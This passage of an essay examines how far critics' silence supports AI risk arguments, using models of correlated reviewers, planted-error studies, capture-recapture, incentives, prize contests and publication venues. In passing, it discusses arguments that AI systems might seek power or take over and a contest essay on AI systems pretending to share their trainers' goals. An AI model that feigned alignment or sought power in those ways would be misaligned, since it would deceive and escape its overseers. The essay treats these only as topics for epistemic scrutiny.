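With the blind spot, the second ten critics add almost nothing. If an argument is flawed and ten critics have missed the flaw, there is a 96% chance that the flaw is one the group can't see, in which case more critics of the same kind won't find it. In general, if a share v of possible flaws is invisible to every critic, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/v, however many critics there are.

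Data on the flaws that critics find may not reveal whether there are others that they all miss. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) found that a simple model of random discovery fitted the data well from 11 studies in which people tested software for features that confuse users. The model would fit just as well if every tester had missed a further set of problems, because those problems would never enter the data.

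Critics in a group tend to miss the same flaws if some flaws are harder to find than others, even if the group has no complete blind spot. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proved this for faults in computer programs. Let θ be the chance that one critic misses a particular flaw. Two critics of the same kind who work separately both miss that flaw with probability θ². Over all possible flaws, the chance that both miss is the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average θ by exactly the variance of θ. In the blind-spot example, the average θ is 0.7, so the chance that both miss would be 0.49 if their misses were independent, but it is actually 0.5125. A flaw that the first critic misses is probably hard for the second to find too, as with flaws that stay hidden for years.

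This research grew out of engineers' hope of making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. The plan relied on the versions rarely failing at the same time. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to Littlewood and colleagues, this experiment and a later one showed that the failures tended to be highly dependent. Several versions together were still considerably more reliable than one, but far less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently.

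*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows a similar result for people who estimate a quantity. A set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. In the simplest case, where all the sources are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation ρ, n sources are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, ten sources are worth about 3.6, and no number of them can be worth more than 5.

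### Why critics miss the same flaws

People who studied the same subject learned to check the same things and take the same things for granted. A group of machine-learning researchers will probably all ask whether an argument describes training realistically, and few will look up the axioms of a theorem in decision theory.

Critics are also less independent if they rely on the same source. If twenty people criticise an AI risk argument after reading only the same summary of it, none of them can find a mistake in a passage that the summary leaves out. Similarly, if twenty people ask the same AI model to check the argument, each may add their own thoughts, but they all share the model's blind spots.

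Reading earlier critics can have the same effect. A newcomer who starts with the published objections to the power-seeking argument will find many about instrumental convergence, and may spend a week on the fourth premise and an hour on the fifth. They may also stop checking a step that several respected people have accepted, which can start what economists call an information cascade. Reading other critics does save a newcomer from rediscovering old objections, and may lead to a better version of one. But if nine of ten critics started from the first one's essay, their silence about the other premises is much weaker evidence for them than the silence of ten people who started from the original text.

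Critics with different strengths can be more likely to find a flaw than the same number of independent critics. Littlewood and colleagues show that two methods of finding faults do better together than the independence formula predicts if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of the possible flaws in an argument are technical and half are philosophical. A machine-learning researcher has a 0.5 chance of finding a technical flaw and a 0.1 chance of finding a philosophical one, and a philosopher has the reverse, so both average 0.3. Ten machine-learning researchers give a likelihood ratio of 5.7. Five researchers and five philosophers give 54, which is higher than the 35 from ten independent critics. The mixed group has an effective number of about 11, compared with 5 for the ten researchers.

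Littlewood and colleagues admit that, in practice, separately written programs may be unlikely to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. They are more optimistic about methods of finding faults, since people can choose methods that target different kinds of fault. Critics of AI risk arguments are probably somewhere in between. An organiser can invite people from several disciplines, but they may all have trouble finding flaws at the borders between disciplines.

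### A hundred planted errors

Nobody has measured how much human critics of AI risk arguments overlap, but Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured the overlap among AI reviewers. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and to two commercial reviewing tools. The errors covered statistics, measurement, causal claims and the generality of the conclusions. The models found nearly every error in an early version of the test, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important text instead of inserting mistakes.

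The best single system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. All the general-purpose models together found 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93.

The eleven set-ups in Litvak's results found an average of 54 of the 100 errors. If each had missed errors independently at its own rate, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so together they should have found all 100, but they missed seven. By the formula for the effective number, the eleven were equivalent to about 3.5 independent reviewers of average ability, or about two as good as the best set-up.

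Litvak also ran each general-purpose model on the papers three times, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. This is an extreme case of varying difficulty, in which a model either finds an error every time or never finds it. The results might have been different at another temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On this evidence, though, asking the same model ten times whether an argument has a flaw should count as consulting one critic.

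A weaker reviewer that works differently can be more useful than a second strong one of the same kind. The commercial tool Refine.ink found only 57 errors, fewer than several of the general-purpose models, but it caught more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did. It also cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. When an AI risk argument needs another critic, what that critic would notice that the others wouldn't may therefore matter more than how good they are on their own.

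Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the test can't give a complete likelihood ratio. If the false positive rate f were 0, silence from all the systems would give a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.07, or about 14. But GPT-5.5 at its high setting made 512 comments on the ten papers, far more than the 71 planted errors it found. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, and some were probably mistakes.

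False alarms matter for human critics too, because each additional critic might get a mistaken objection accepted. Suppose each of ten independent critics has a 0.05 chance of persuading informed readers that a sound argument is flawed. Then f is 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40, and the likelihood ratio from silence is 0.60 / 0.028, or about 21 instead of 35.

The exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern, because an AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error and Litvak only spot-checked the results. All ten papers were in psychology, but Litvak reports that a University of Chicago group used the same method in eight subject areas and that its best set-up found 71.6% of the errors.

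### What is missing from the page

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (recording research plans before collecting data) and the assurance that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

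An AI risk argument may omit a premise that one of its steps needs. For example, the step from "power would help with most goals" to "many AI systems will try to take power from humans" also requires that the systems' other goals won't hold them back. An argument may also omit a condition, such as the assumption of complete preferences in the coherence argument, or a rival explanation, such as a reason why a system that isn't seeking power might appear to seek it in an experiment.

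Many critics may well share a blind spot for these omissions. A missing premise is harder to notice than a false sentence, because the reader has to know already that the argument needs it. Readers who share the author's background may supply the premise themselves without realising that the author never stated it or argued for it.

Human critics may be better than the AI systems were at noticing omissions. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked whether any measures had been left out, and psychologists now expect papers to say whether they report all of them. There is no agreed list of what an AI risk argument must include. A critic can compensate by writing down what the conclusion would require before reading the author's support for it, then comparing that list with the full text, since a summary may omit a premise that the author defended at length.

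Litvak's figure of seven in a hundred depends on how many errors of each type Litvak chose to plant, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of fatal flaws that critics can't see. Nobody knows how common each type is in real papers, let alone in AI risk arguments. If carefully edited arguments usually fail through omissions, the share could be much larger.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

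Biologists often need to know how many animals live in an area without being able to count them all. In a method called *capture–recapture*, they catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is:

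N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

The same method works for flaws if two critics write separate lists. Suppose one critic lists 12 valid flaws in an argument, another lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6, or 20 flaws. Together the critics have found 16 distinct flaws, so about 4 have not been found.

This could help estimate d, although most of the flaws on such lists would be minor. If two critics have found 16 of about 20 flaws, they had roughly a 0.8 chance of finding any given one. If fatal flaws are as easy to find as minor ones, the critics' failure to find a fatal flaw gives a likelihood ratio of about 5, provided they would have reported one and readers would have recognised it. Fatal flaws may well be harder to find, because the author has the strongest reason to look for them before publishing.

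The formula assumes that nothing enters or leaves the population between the two catches, so both critics must read the same version of the argument. It also assumes that neither critic's list influenced the other's, and that all flaws are equally easy to find.

The last assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose an argument has 10 easy flaws, which each of two critics finds with probability 0.8, and 20 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each critic lists 10 flaws, and 6.6 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 15 flaws instead of 30. Together the critics have found about 13, so they would conclude that they had missed only one or two, when they had missed almost 17. Their lists overlap so much because both critics find the easy flaws, and a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many flaws are left. The estimate is also too low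 if the critics discuss the argument before writing their lists.

Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known defects. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used lists of defects that individual NASA professionals had found in descriptions of what a planned program should do, such as the software for a cash machine or a satellite ground station. Each document had between 15 and 29 defects. They combined the lists into simulated teams, used six versions of the method to estimate the number of defects from each team's lists, and compared the estimates with the true number.

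The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, no version was accurate enough to be useful, and even the best version with three had a typical error above 27%. With four or more, versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had typical errors between 5% and 16%. These versions use the defects that only one or two inspectors found, because if many defects were found by only one inspector, all the inspectors probably missed many more.

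*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) analyzed the same data more fully and also varied the number of defects. The estimates were noticeably worse with 6 defects than with 12. Some were far too high, and with three inspectors one estimate was fifteen times the true number.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They proposed a correction based on past experience. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reported that most evaluations recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but that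 engineers still needed experience of using it in practice.

AI risk arguments would be harder to assess than NASA's documents. The engineers had a list of the real defects, so they could ignore mistaken complaints, and two people checked whether differently worded reports described the same defect. Critics of a philosophical argument may disagree about which flaws are real and whether two objections describe the same flaw. Mistaken objections make the estimate too high, because two critics seldom make the same mistake. If each critic in the first example added four mistaken objections that the other didn't make, the formula would give 16 × 14 / 6, or about 37 flaws instead of 20.

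Specialization among critics can also inflate the estimate. Briand and colleagues point out that inspectors who look for different types of defect will find fewer of the same ones. If a machine-learning researcher lists 12 flaws, a decision theorist lists 10, and only one flaw is on both lists, the formula gives a total of 120. But the overlap may be small only because the two critics concentrated on different premises.

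Published criticism of AI risk arguments doesn't provide suitable lists, because most critics write about the one or two objections they think strongest, and many have read earlier critics first. To use the method, someone would have to ask at least four people with varied backgrounds to list every flaw they could find in the same text before talking to one another or reading any published objections. Judges would then have to decide which flaws were valid and which were duplicates. Even if the estimate came out too low, the lists would show which premises several critics had examined and which none of them had mentioned.

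## Incentives to look for flaws and to report them

Someone who could find a flaw in an AI risk argument may have no reason to look for one, or may have good reason to keep quiet after finding one. The decision to search affects the first two of the four links in the detection probability, and the decision to publish is the third.

| Group | Searching for a flaw | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | They employ people who understand the technology, but ignoring the argument costs them nothing | A refutation would weaken the case for regulation, though readers would suspect self-interest |
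| Safety organisations | They might avoid years of misdirected work, but the search takes time from that work | Staff would put their own jobs and their colleagues' grants at risk |
| Funders of safety work | They might avoid wasting money, but few have time to search themselves | They could redirect their grants, at the price of admitting a mistake |
| Academics | It takes weeks of reading outside their own discipline | Colleagues who never took the argument seriously would give little credit for refuting it |
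| Forum members | They work unpaid, on a topic their friends care about | A good critique brings attention, and a mistaken or rude one costs them standing |

Most of the table is inferred from what each group stands to gain or lose, because there is little direct evidence about motives. AI companies have mixed incentives to refute these arguments, so their failure to publish a refutation is less informative than it might seem. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) attributes the field's long history of strong claims partly to the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around AI. Claims that AI could end civilisation also make it sound powerful enough to be worth investing in, so a company may see no need to dispute them.

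A newspaper column takes an academic much less work than a rigorous paper. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds plenty of criticism in the media but hardly any scholarly publications that systematically develop the case against the risk arguments. Academics who do publish doubts may also get an unflattering label. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) borrows its vocabulary from work on science denialism and defines "AI risk denial" to include unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. It also calls sceptics very smart and ethical people, so the penalty is mild, but a young researcher might still prefer another topic.

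### How popularity comes to look like scrutiny

In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Ben Garfinkel described two habits that protect weak arguments. People who doubt an argument assume that someone more expert has an answer, perhaps in a private document, so they don't write their doubts down. When many people accept an argument, others assume those people have vetted it heavily, so they don't check it themselves.

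The first habit can hide a flaw that several people have already noticed. Suppose twenty people read a flawed argument and each has an independent 0.1 chance of noticing the flaw, so that two notice it on average. If each person who notices has a 0.9 chance of publishing an objection, the chance of at least one published objection is 1 − 0.91^20, or 0.85. If each has only a 0.1 chance of publishing, the chance of at least one objection falls to 1 − 0.99^20, or 0.18. If readers would recognise a published objection as fatal and f is 0, the likelihood ratio from silence falls from 6.6 to 1.2, although the readers' ability and effort are the same in both cases. Each silent doubter also sees that nobody else has objected, and may take this as a sign that the doubt was foolish.

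The assumption that an answer exists in private is reasonable, since much review happens before publication. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they become superintelligent. According to the group's *About Us*, hundreds of people reviewed the text before its release. Anyone who doubted the forecasts could reasonably have supposed that one of those people had raised the same doubt.

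Soon afterwards, a reader named Peter Johnson objected that one of the models behind the dates assumed such rapidly accelerating progress that it would predict human-level AI within a few years from almost any starting point. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had built that part of the model in a quick and dirty way, but defended the accelerating trend as a real possibility and said it had relied more on another model. Either no reviewer had noticed the problem, or someone had and the team had left the model as it was. In both cases, a reader would have been wrong to stay silent out of trust in the private review.

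Garfinkel's second habit can start an information cascade, in which people copy earlier verdicts instead of adding new ones. Suppose readers judge an argument one after another, and each announces a verdict. Each starts at even odds that the argument is sound, and each reader's own reading is right 60% of the time. The first reader follows their own reading. The second does too, if we assume that readers trust their own reading when the evidence is balanced, because two conflicting readings cancel out. If the first two both endorse the argument, the third will endorse it even after a reading that suggests a flaw, because two favourable readings outweigh one unfavourable one. The fourth reader knows this, so they learn nothing from the third verdict and endorse the argument too, whatever their own reading suggests.

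The first two readers both endorse a sound argument with probability 0.6², or 0.36, and a flawed one with probability 0.4², or 0.16. Ten endorsements in a row, or even a thousand, therefore give a likelihood ratio of only 0.36 / 0.16, or 2.25, which should raise an onlooker's confidence from 50% to 69%. An onlooker who mistook ten endorsements for independent judgements would calculate a ratio of 1.5^10, or about 58, and end up 98% confident. If the first two readers disagree, the third starts afresh, so about 31% of flawed arguments eventually get nearly everyone's approval.

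Readers in this model announce only a verdict, but real critics can also give reasons, and one clear explanation of a flaw might undo the effect of any number of endorsements. Cascades are therefore most dangerous when doubters keep their reasons to themselves, so Garfinkel's two habits are worse together than either would be alone. His account of how common these habits are is an informed insider's impression. An anonymous survey could test it by asking people who accept an argument which steps they checked and which doubts they never published.

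### Believers stay and doubters leave

Even if everyone spoke freely, the people who know an argument best would mostly be people who believe it. Philip Trammell explains why in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. Someone who encounters an unusual claim first hears one round of arguments for it. If the arguments seem weak, the person objects and leaves. If they seem strong enough, the person stays for a second round, which answers some objections, and so on. How strong an argument seems to someone depends on its real strength plus some random error. After a few rounds, most of those left are believers, but they are also the people who happened to find the early rounds persuasive.

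Suppose 200 of 1,000 people like this style of argument and have a 0.9 chance of accepting each round, while the other 800 have a 0.3 chance. About 167 people accept the first three rounds and reach the fourth, and 146 of them are from the first group. Of the 167, 82% accept the fourth round, but only 42% would have accepted it if all 1,000 had heard it. A supporter could truthfully say that most people who have studied the argument in depth agree with it, but this filtering would have produced that majority whether or not the argument was sound.

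Trammell adds that long arguments can make believers feel even more secure. If an argument has ten steps and each person has an independent 0.9 chance of accepting each step, only 35% of people will accept all ten. The other 65% will object to different steps. A believer who checks any one sceptic's objection will find that about nine people in ten disagree with it, and may conclude that the sceptics are all confused.

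In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied the idea of selection to AI risk, saying that people who are convinced by the arguments stay and develop them, while the unconvinced leave. This is one possible explanation for the link between familiarity and concern in Field's survey. According to the linkpost that quotes Trammell, it is hard to tell when selection has misled a group. If a few exceptionally able people can follow an argument that others can't, a small group of believers may be right, but from outside it looks much like a group that selection has misled.

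Selection therefore makes agreement among engaged readers weak evidence for the argument, but not evidence against it. It also affects how many critics examine each step. If most sceptics find the first premise of the power-seeking argument implausible and stop there, few of them will work on the fifth, so the later premises may be poorly tested.

### Critics who like the conclusion

Selection would matter less if believers read as critically as doubters. The best experimental evidence that they may not is the orthopaedics trial that EASE summarised. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues, who published the trial in 2010, invented a paper comparing two ways of using antibiotics to prevent infection and planted errors in it. Reviewers found more errors when the paper reported no difference between the treatments.

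Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive version. They scored the same methods section 7.53 in the no-difference version and 8.24 in the positive one. Science News' *Reviewers prefer positive findings* reports that at one journal, 98% of the 55 reviewers who read the positive version recommended publishing it, compared with 71% of the 55 who read the no-difference version. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap that could be chance. Seth Leopold, one of the researchers, told Science News for *Journal bias* that a dull result might justify rejection but shouldn't have changed how reviewers graded the methods.

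If a critic who dislikes an argument's conclusion has a 0.3 chance of finding a flaw, and liking the conclusion reduces that chance in the same proportion as in the trial, a critic who likes it has a chance of about 0.145. Assuming f is 0 and any flaw the critics found would become an accepted refutation, silence from five independent critics gives a likelihood ratio of 5.9 if they dislike the conclusion and 2.2 if they like it.

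The trial doesn't directly measure the effect of liking a conclusion, since few of the reviewers can have had much at stake in the choice of antibiotics. Readers of a paper that finds no difference also wonder why it found none and check the methods, whereas a positive result seems to need less explaining. Something similar may well happen with AI risk arguments, since a reader who finds a conclusion absurd looks for the step that led to it. But the effect could be much larger or smaller for a philosophical argument whose readers have built careers on the answer.

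Hostile critics have the opposite fault of objecting to sound arguments too. Suppose a hostile critic has a 0.6 chance of publishing an objection to a flawed argument and a 0.4 chance of publishing one to a sound argument, while a friendly critic's chances are 0.15 and 0.02. The hostile critic's objection multiplies the odds that the argument is flawed by 1.5, and their silence multiplies the odds that it is sound by 1.5. The friendly critic's objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 7.5, while their silence multiplies the odds of soundness by only about 1.15. Readers should therefore give much more weight to a flaw published by a known supporter of an AI risk argument than to an objection from a known opponent, unless the opponent gives a reason that readers can check.

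### Two prizes for changing a funder's mind

If people have too little reason to search for flaws or publish them, a funder can pay them to do so. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic group funded mostly by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered unusually large sums. Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) told its readership of academic philosophers that the money was for arguments that changed the fund's views on AI.

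The Future Fund offered prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million and said it wanted to expose its assumptions to intense outside scrutiny. The top prize was for moving the fund's probability that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), below 3% or above 75%. Moving its probability of AGI by 2043 past either limit would also win the top prize. The fund promised another $200,000 for significant original analysis. Some prizes depended on a separate panel of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the company Good Judgment would choose the panel.

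FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the December deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and according to an update to the announcement, payment seemed very unlikely. The offer may still have prompted some criticism. *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, the AI Alignment Forum's page for posts with the contest's tag, includes Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI won't take over the world by out-planning everyone. Both pieces might have appeared without a prize. Nobody collected the $1.5 million because FTX went bankrupt, so the unclaimed prize is not a sign that the arguments were strong.

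The threshold was also demanding, since a judge who began at 15% would have had to divide the odds of catastrophe by almost six to get below 3%. If the judge had other reasons for concern, an essay could expose a fatal flaw in one argument without changing the odds that much. The fund was paying for changes in its view of the conclusion, so even if the contest had been completed and no one had won the top prize, the result would have revealed little about whether any particular argument was sound.

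Open Philanthropy, a larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, then ran its own contest. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) said the organisation wanted to test its arguments about AI continually. Open Philanthropy (2023) called the contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's and offered much less, $225,000 over six prizes. It hoped that people who had begun work for the earlier contest would publish that work. The contest accepted work first published between September 2022 and May 2023. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* warned that essays over 5,000 words would be harder to engage with, which is a tight limit for anyone trying to refute a book.

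*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000, chosen from 135 entries. Most of the winners challenged some part of the case for concern. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope argued against using human evolution as evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. David Wheaton estimated a chance of under 1% that AI systems will by default only pretend to share their trainers' goals, and Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.

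The average payment per entry was about $1,700, or $17 an hour if a serious entry took a hundred hours. An entrant had less than a one in twenty chance of receiving anything. For an academic, this is a small incentive to look for flaws, although it may have been a good reason to finish and publish a critique that was already half written.

### When the judges hold the view under attack

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, and the organisation was funding work to reduce the risks that the winning essays played down. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays and that another panel might reasonably have chosen differently. When a reader asked how much the essays had changed the judges' minds, Schukraft replied that they hadn't moved the judges' views very much as a group. The contest was meant to find the best challenges to those views, so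 the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical.

The six prizes are almost no evidence about soundness, because Open Philanthropy planned to award six whether or not any entry exposed a fatal flaw. The fact that the judges did not change their minds is more relevant but still weak evidence. Suppose an argument has a fatal flaw and there is a 0.6 chance that someone submits an essay exposing it. If neutral judges would recognise the flaw with probability 0.7, the fact that they were not convinced gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or about 1.7, in favour of soundness. If committed judges would recognise it with probability 0.2, the ratio is only 1.14. A concession from committed judges would be much stronger evidence than one from neutral judges, for the same reason that a supporter's objection counts for more than an opponent's.

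The organisers have a reasonable defence. A funder has more to gain from finding a mistake than almost anyone else, since it would otherwise keep spending large sums on the wrong problem. It also knows which arguments its decisions depend on, whereas outside judges might reward clever attacks on claims that nobody at the organisation relies on. Schukraft says the judges liked some entries that argued clearly for conclusions the judges rejected, because a clear argument is easier for others to answer. The judges also gave first prize to an attack on one of the better-known reasons for alarm, which suggests they wanted more than reassurance.

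They gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and specialists debated such risks in 2022. Open Philanthropy considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament, which ended before the contest launched, so the contest's prizes had not prompted this work. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research, 28 times the contest's prize money. For slow and expensive scrutiny, paying people before they start is probably more effective than offering a prize at the end, but it leaves critics dependent on the funder for their next grant.

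### Bounties, bets and a paid critic

For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project offered smaller and more specific rewards: $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A bounty for an error makes it easier for judges to admit a mistake, because they can pay it without giving up their conclusion.

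In 2025, a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the timeline models behind the AI 2027 scenario. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and the team awarded titotal $500. The team agreed that a graph it had publicised misrepresented the model's typical output, and it dropped one of its arguments for accelerating progress. But Lifland maintained that the critique didn't overturn the core conclusion that AI might plausibly become a superhuman programmer by 2027. He also doubted at first that it would change the team's median date much, but later added that the resulting corrections plausibly might. The verdict that titotal had found real errors but no fatal flaw was the team's assessment of its own work.

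Publishing the critique also drew mild social disapproval. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance but objected to the word "bad" in the title and elsewhere. Politeness may make authors more willing to listen, but if a forum polices tone strictly, some critics will soften a serious objection until readers miss its importance, and others won't write it.

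People who had worked on AI 2027 could dissent openly. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied some of the scenario's estimates, and *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) set out the company's disagreement on the day the scenario came out. Insiders like these have already done the work of understanding the argument, so an organisation that lets them publish their objections gets expert criticism with little extra effort.

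The AI Futures Project also invited sceptics to bet, so that someone else would decide who was right. It announced two bets in the round-up of reactions. Diego Basch bet $100 against $100 that no AI would reach the team's superhuman-programmer milestone by the end of 2028, with the software executive Guillermo Rauch as judge. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against $100 that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than an earlier scenario by its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. The judges for that bet will come from a list that includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time. Most of the bets offered were about whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028. Bets work well for dated predictions like these, but they can't settle whether a step in the power-seeking argument is valid, and if misaligned AI did take over, whoever had bet on it would probably be unable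 to collect.

The group paid a part-time consultant to find problems in its next scenario, *AI 2040*, before releasing it in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project fixed some of the problems and asked the consultant to write publicly about the rest. The critique came out with the scenario, and the project didn't review it first. The consultant objected, among other things, that the scenario accepted a sudden jump in AI capabilities too uncritically, which Kokotajlo disputed. The consultant also warned readers not to treat a critic paid by the project as fully unbiased. The arrangement rewarded both finding flaws and publishing them, and the fee didn't depend on whether Kokotajlo agreed.

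## Venue, and whether a refutation would be noticed

Where an AI risk argument is published largely determines who reads it closely and for how long. A critic who finds a flaw in it also has to choose where to publish, and that choice determines whether people who rely on the argument will ever see the objection. The table describes typical cases.

| Venue | Who reads closely | Time spent | Are objections on record? | Must the author reply? |
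|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic journal | Two or three referees picked by an editor | A few hours each | Rarely, because reports are confidential | Yes, before publication |
| Open forum | Anyone interested, mostly regulars | Minutes, occasionally weeks | Yes, directly below the post | No, though silence may look bad |
| Book, with press reviews | Reviewers and a few specialists | Hours to days | Yes, but scattered | No |
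| Private document | Colleagues the author invites | Varies widely | Only for people with access | No |
| Forecasting tournament | Recruited participants | Tens of hours | Yes, in the organisers' files | The organisers pay people to try |

### What two referees add

If each of two referees has a 0.3 chance of finding a given flaw, close to the *BMJ* reviewers' 29%, both miss it with probability 0.7², or 0.49. Assume the editor rejects every paper in which a referee finds a fatal flaw and never rejects a sound one. Acceptance then gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.49, or about 2, which raises a reader's confidence that the paper is sound from 50% to 67%. For a flaw at the border of the referees' field, where each might have a 0.05 chance of finding it, the ratio is only 1.11.

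Even the ratio of 2 assumes that the author tried only one journal. If an author sends the same flawed paper to up to three journals, each with two new referees, the probability that all three reject it is 0.51³, or 0.13. The paper appears somewhere with probability 0.87, and the likelihood ratio from publication falls to 1.15. Readers can't tell how many journals turned a paper down, because they usually never see the referees' reports. A referee may have written a good refutation that only the author and one editor have read. Many authors repair a paper after a bad report, which improves the argument, but outsiders still don't know which steps the referees checked.

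An editor also has to find suitable referees. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, was the main home of expertise on the risks of advanced AI. If so, no pair of referees could vouch for a whole AI risk argument. Referees could still vouch for parts of it. For example, decision theorists can referee a claim about rational choice without knowing anything about neural networks.

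### Thorstad's complaint about forums

David Thorstad has argued that people in effective altruism, the movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, publish too many of their central ideas without peer review. They post them on blogs and forums whose readers mostly share their outlook. Any review comes afterwards, from whoever chooses to comment. Few commenters have spent years on the subject, and they usually can't stop publication or insist on a revision. When a foundation commissions expert reviews of a report, it tends to tell the report's author who the reviewers are, so a reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with the foundation has a reason to be gentle.

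Thorstad cites studies in which grant proposals and economics papers that reviewers rated highly later received more citations. These studies show that reviewers can recognise work that other academics will use, but they provide little evidence about whether reviewers find mistakes. The planted-error tests suggest that reviewers miss most of them.

Thorstad also says that most scholars ignore confident and surprising claims from people without the usual credentials because they decide the work isn't worth reading, which matters more for the detection probability. If so, the venue lowers the probability of the first link, that competent critics engage at all. Academics' silence about a forum post is therefore weak evidence that the post is sound, even if it is well known on the forum.

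Defenders of the forums reply that forum posts attract more criticism than journal papers do, and sooner. AI research moves quickly, and a paper may be out of date by the time referees have finished with it. Anyone can comment on a forum post, and objections stay on the same page as the argument, where later readers can find them. For example, outsiders published detailed criticisms of the models in *AI 2027* within months.

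Having more readers can make up for a lack of skill. Ten forum readers who each have an independent 0.07 chance of finding a flaw are about as likely to find it as two referees at 0.3. But a forum, unlike a journal, doesn't guarantee any readers. Forum readers are also less independent, because they can see earlier comments and vote counts. The defenders are probably right about widely discussed posts, while Thorstad is probably right about an ordinary post with three friendly comments.

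### Instrumental convergence moves into the journals

Since 2024, philosophers have been publishing critiques of instrumental convergence in academic journals. *Instrumental divergence* (Gallow 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, was one of the first. Gallow had already posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a forum to ask for feedback, so the paper went through both forum and journal review.

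Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents each possible set of desires as a function that gives every possible state of the world a number, and spreads probability over all such functions. He then asks whether an ideally rational Sia, choosing among *n* acts, has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing a particular one. If so, that act is "convergent" in a weak sense.

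Gallow finds three such biases. Sia will tend to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources would delay her. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

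The paper also separates the claim that resources would be useful to Sia from the claim that she would pursue them. Thorstad's example of robbing a bank relies on the same distinction, citing both Gallow's paper and Thorstad's own earlier work for it, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent discoveries of a flaw.

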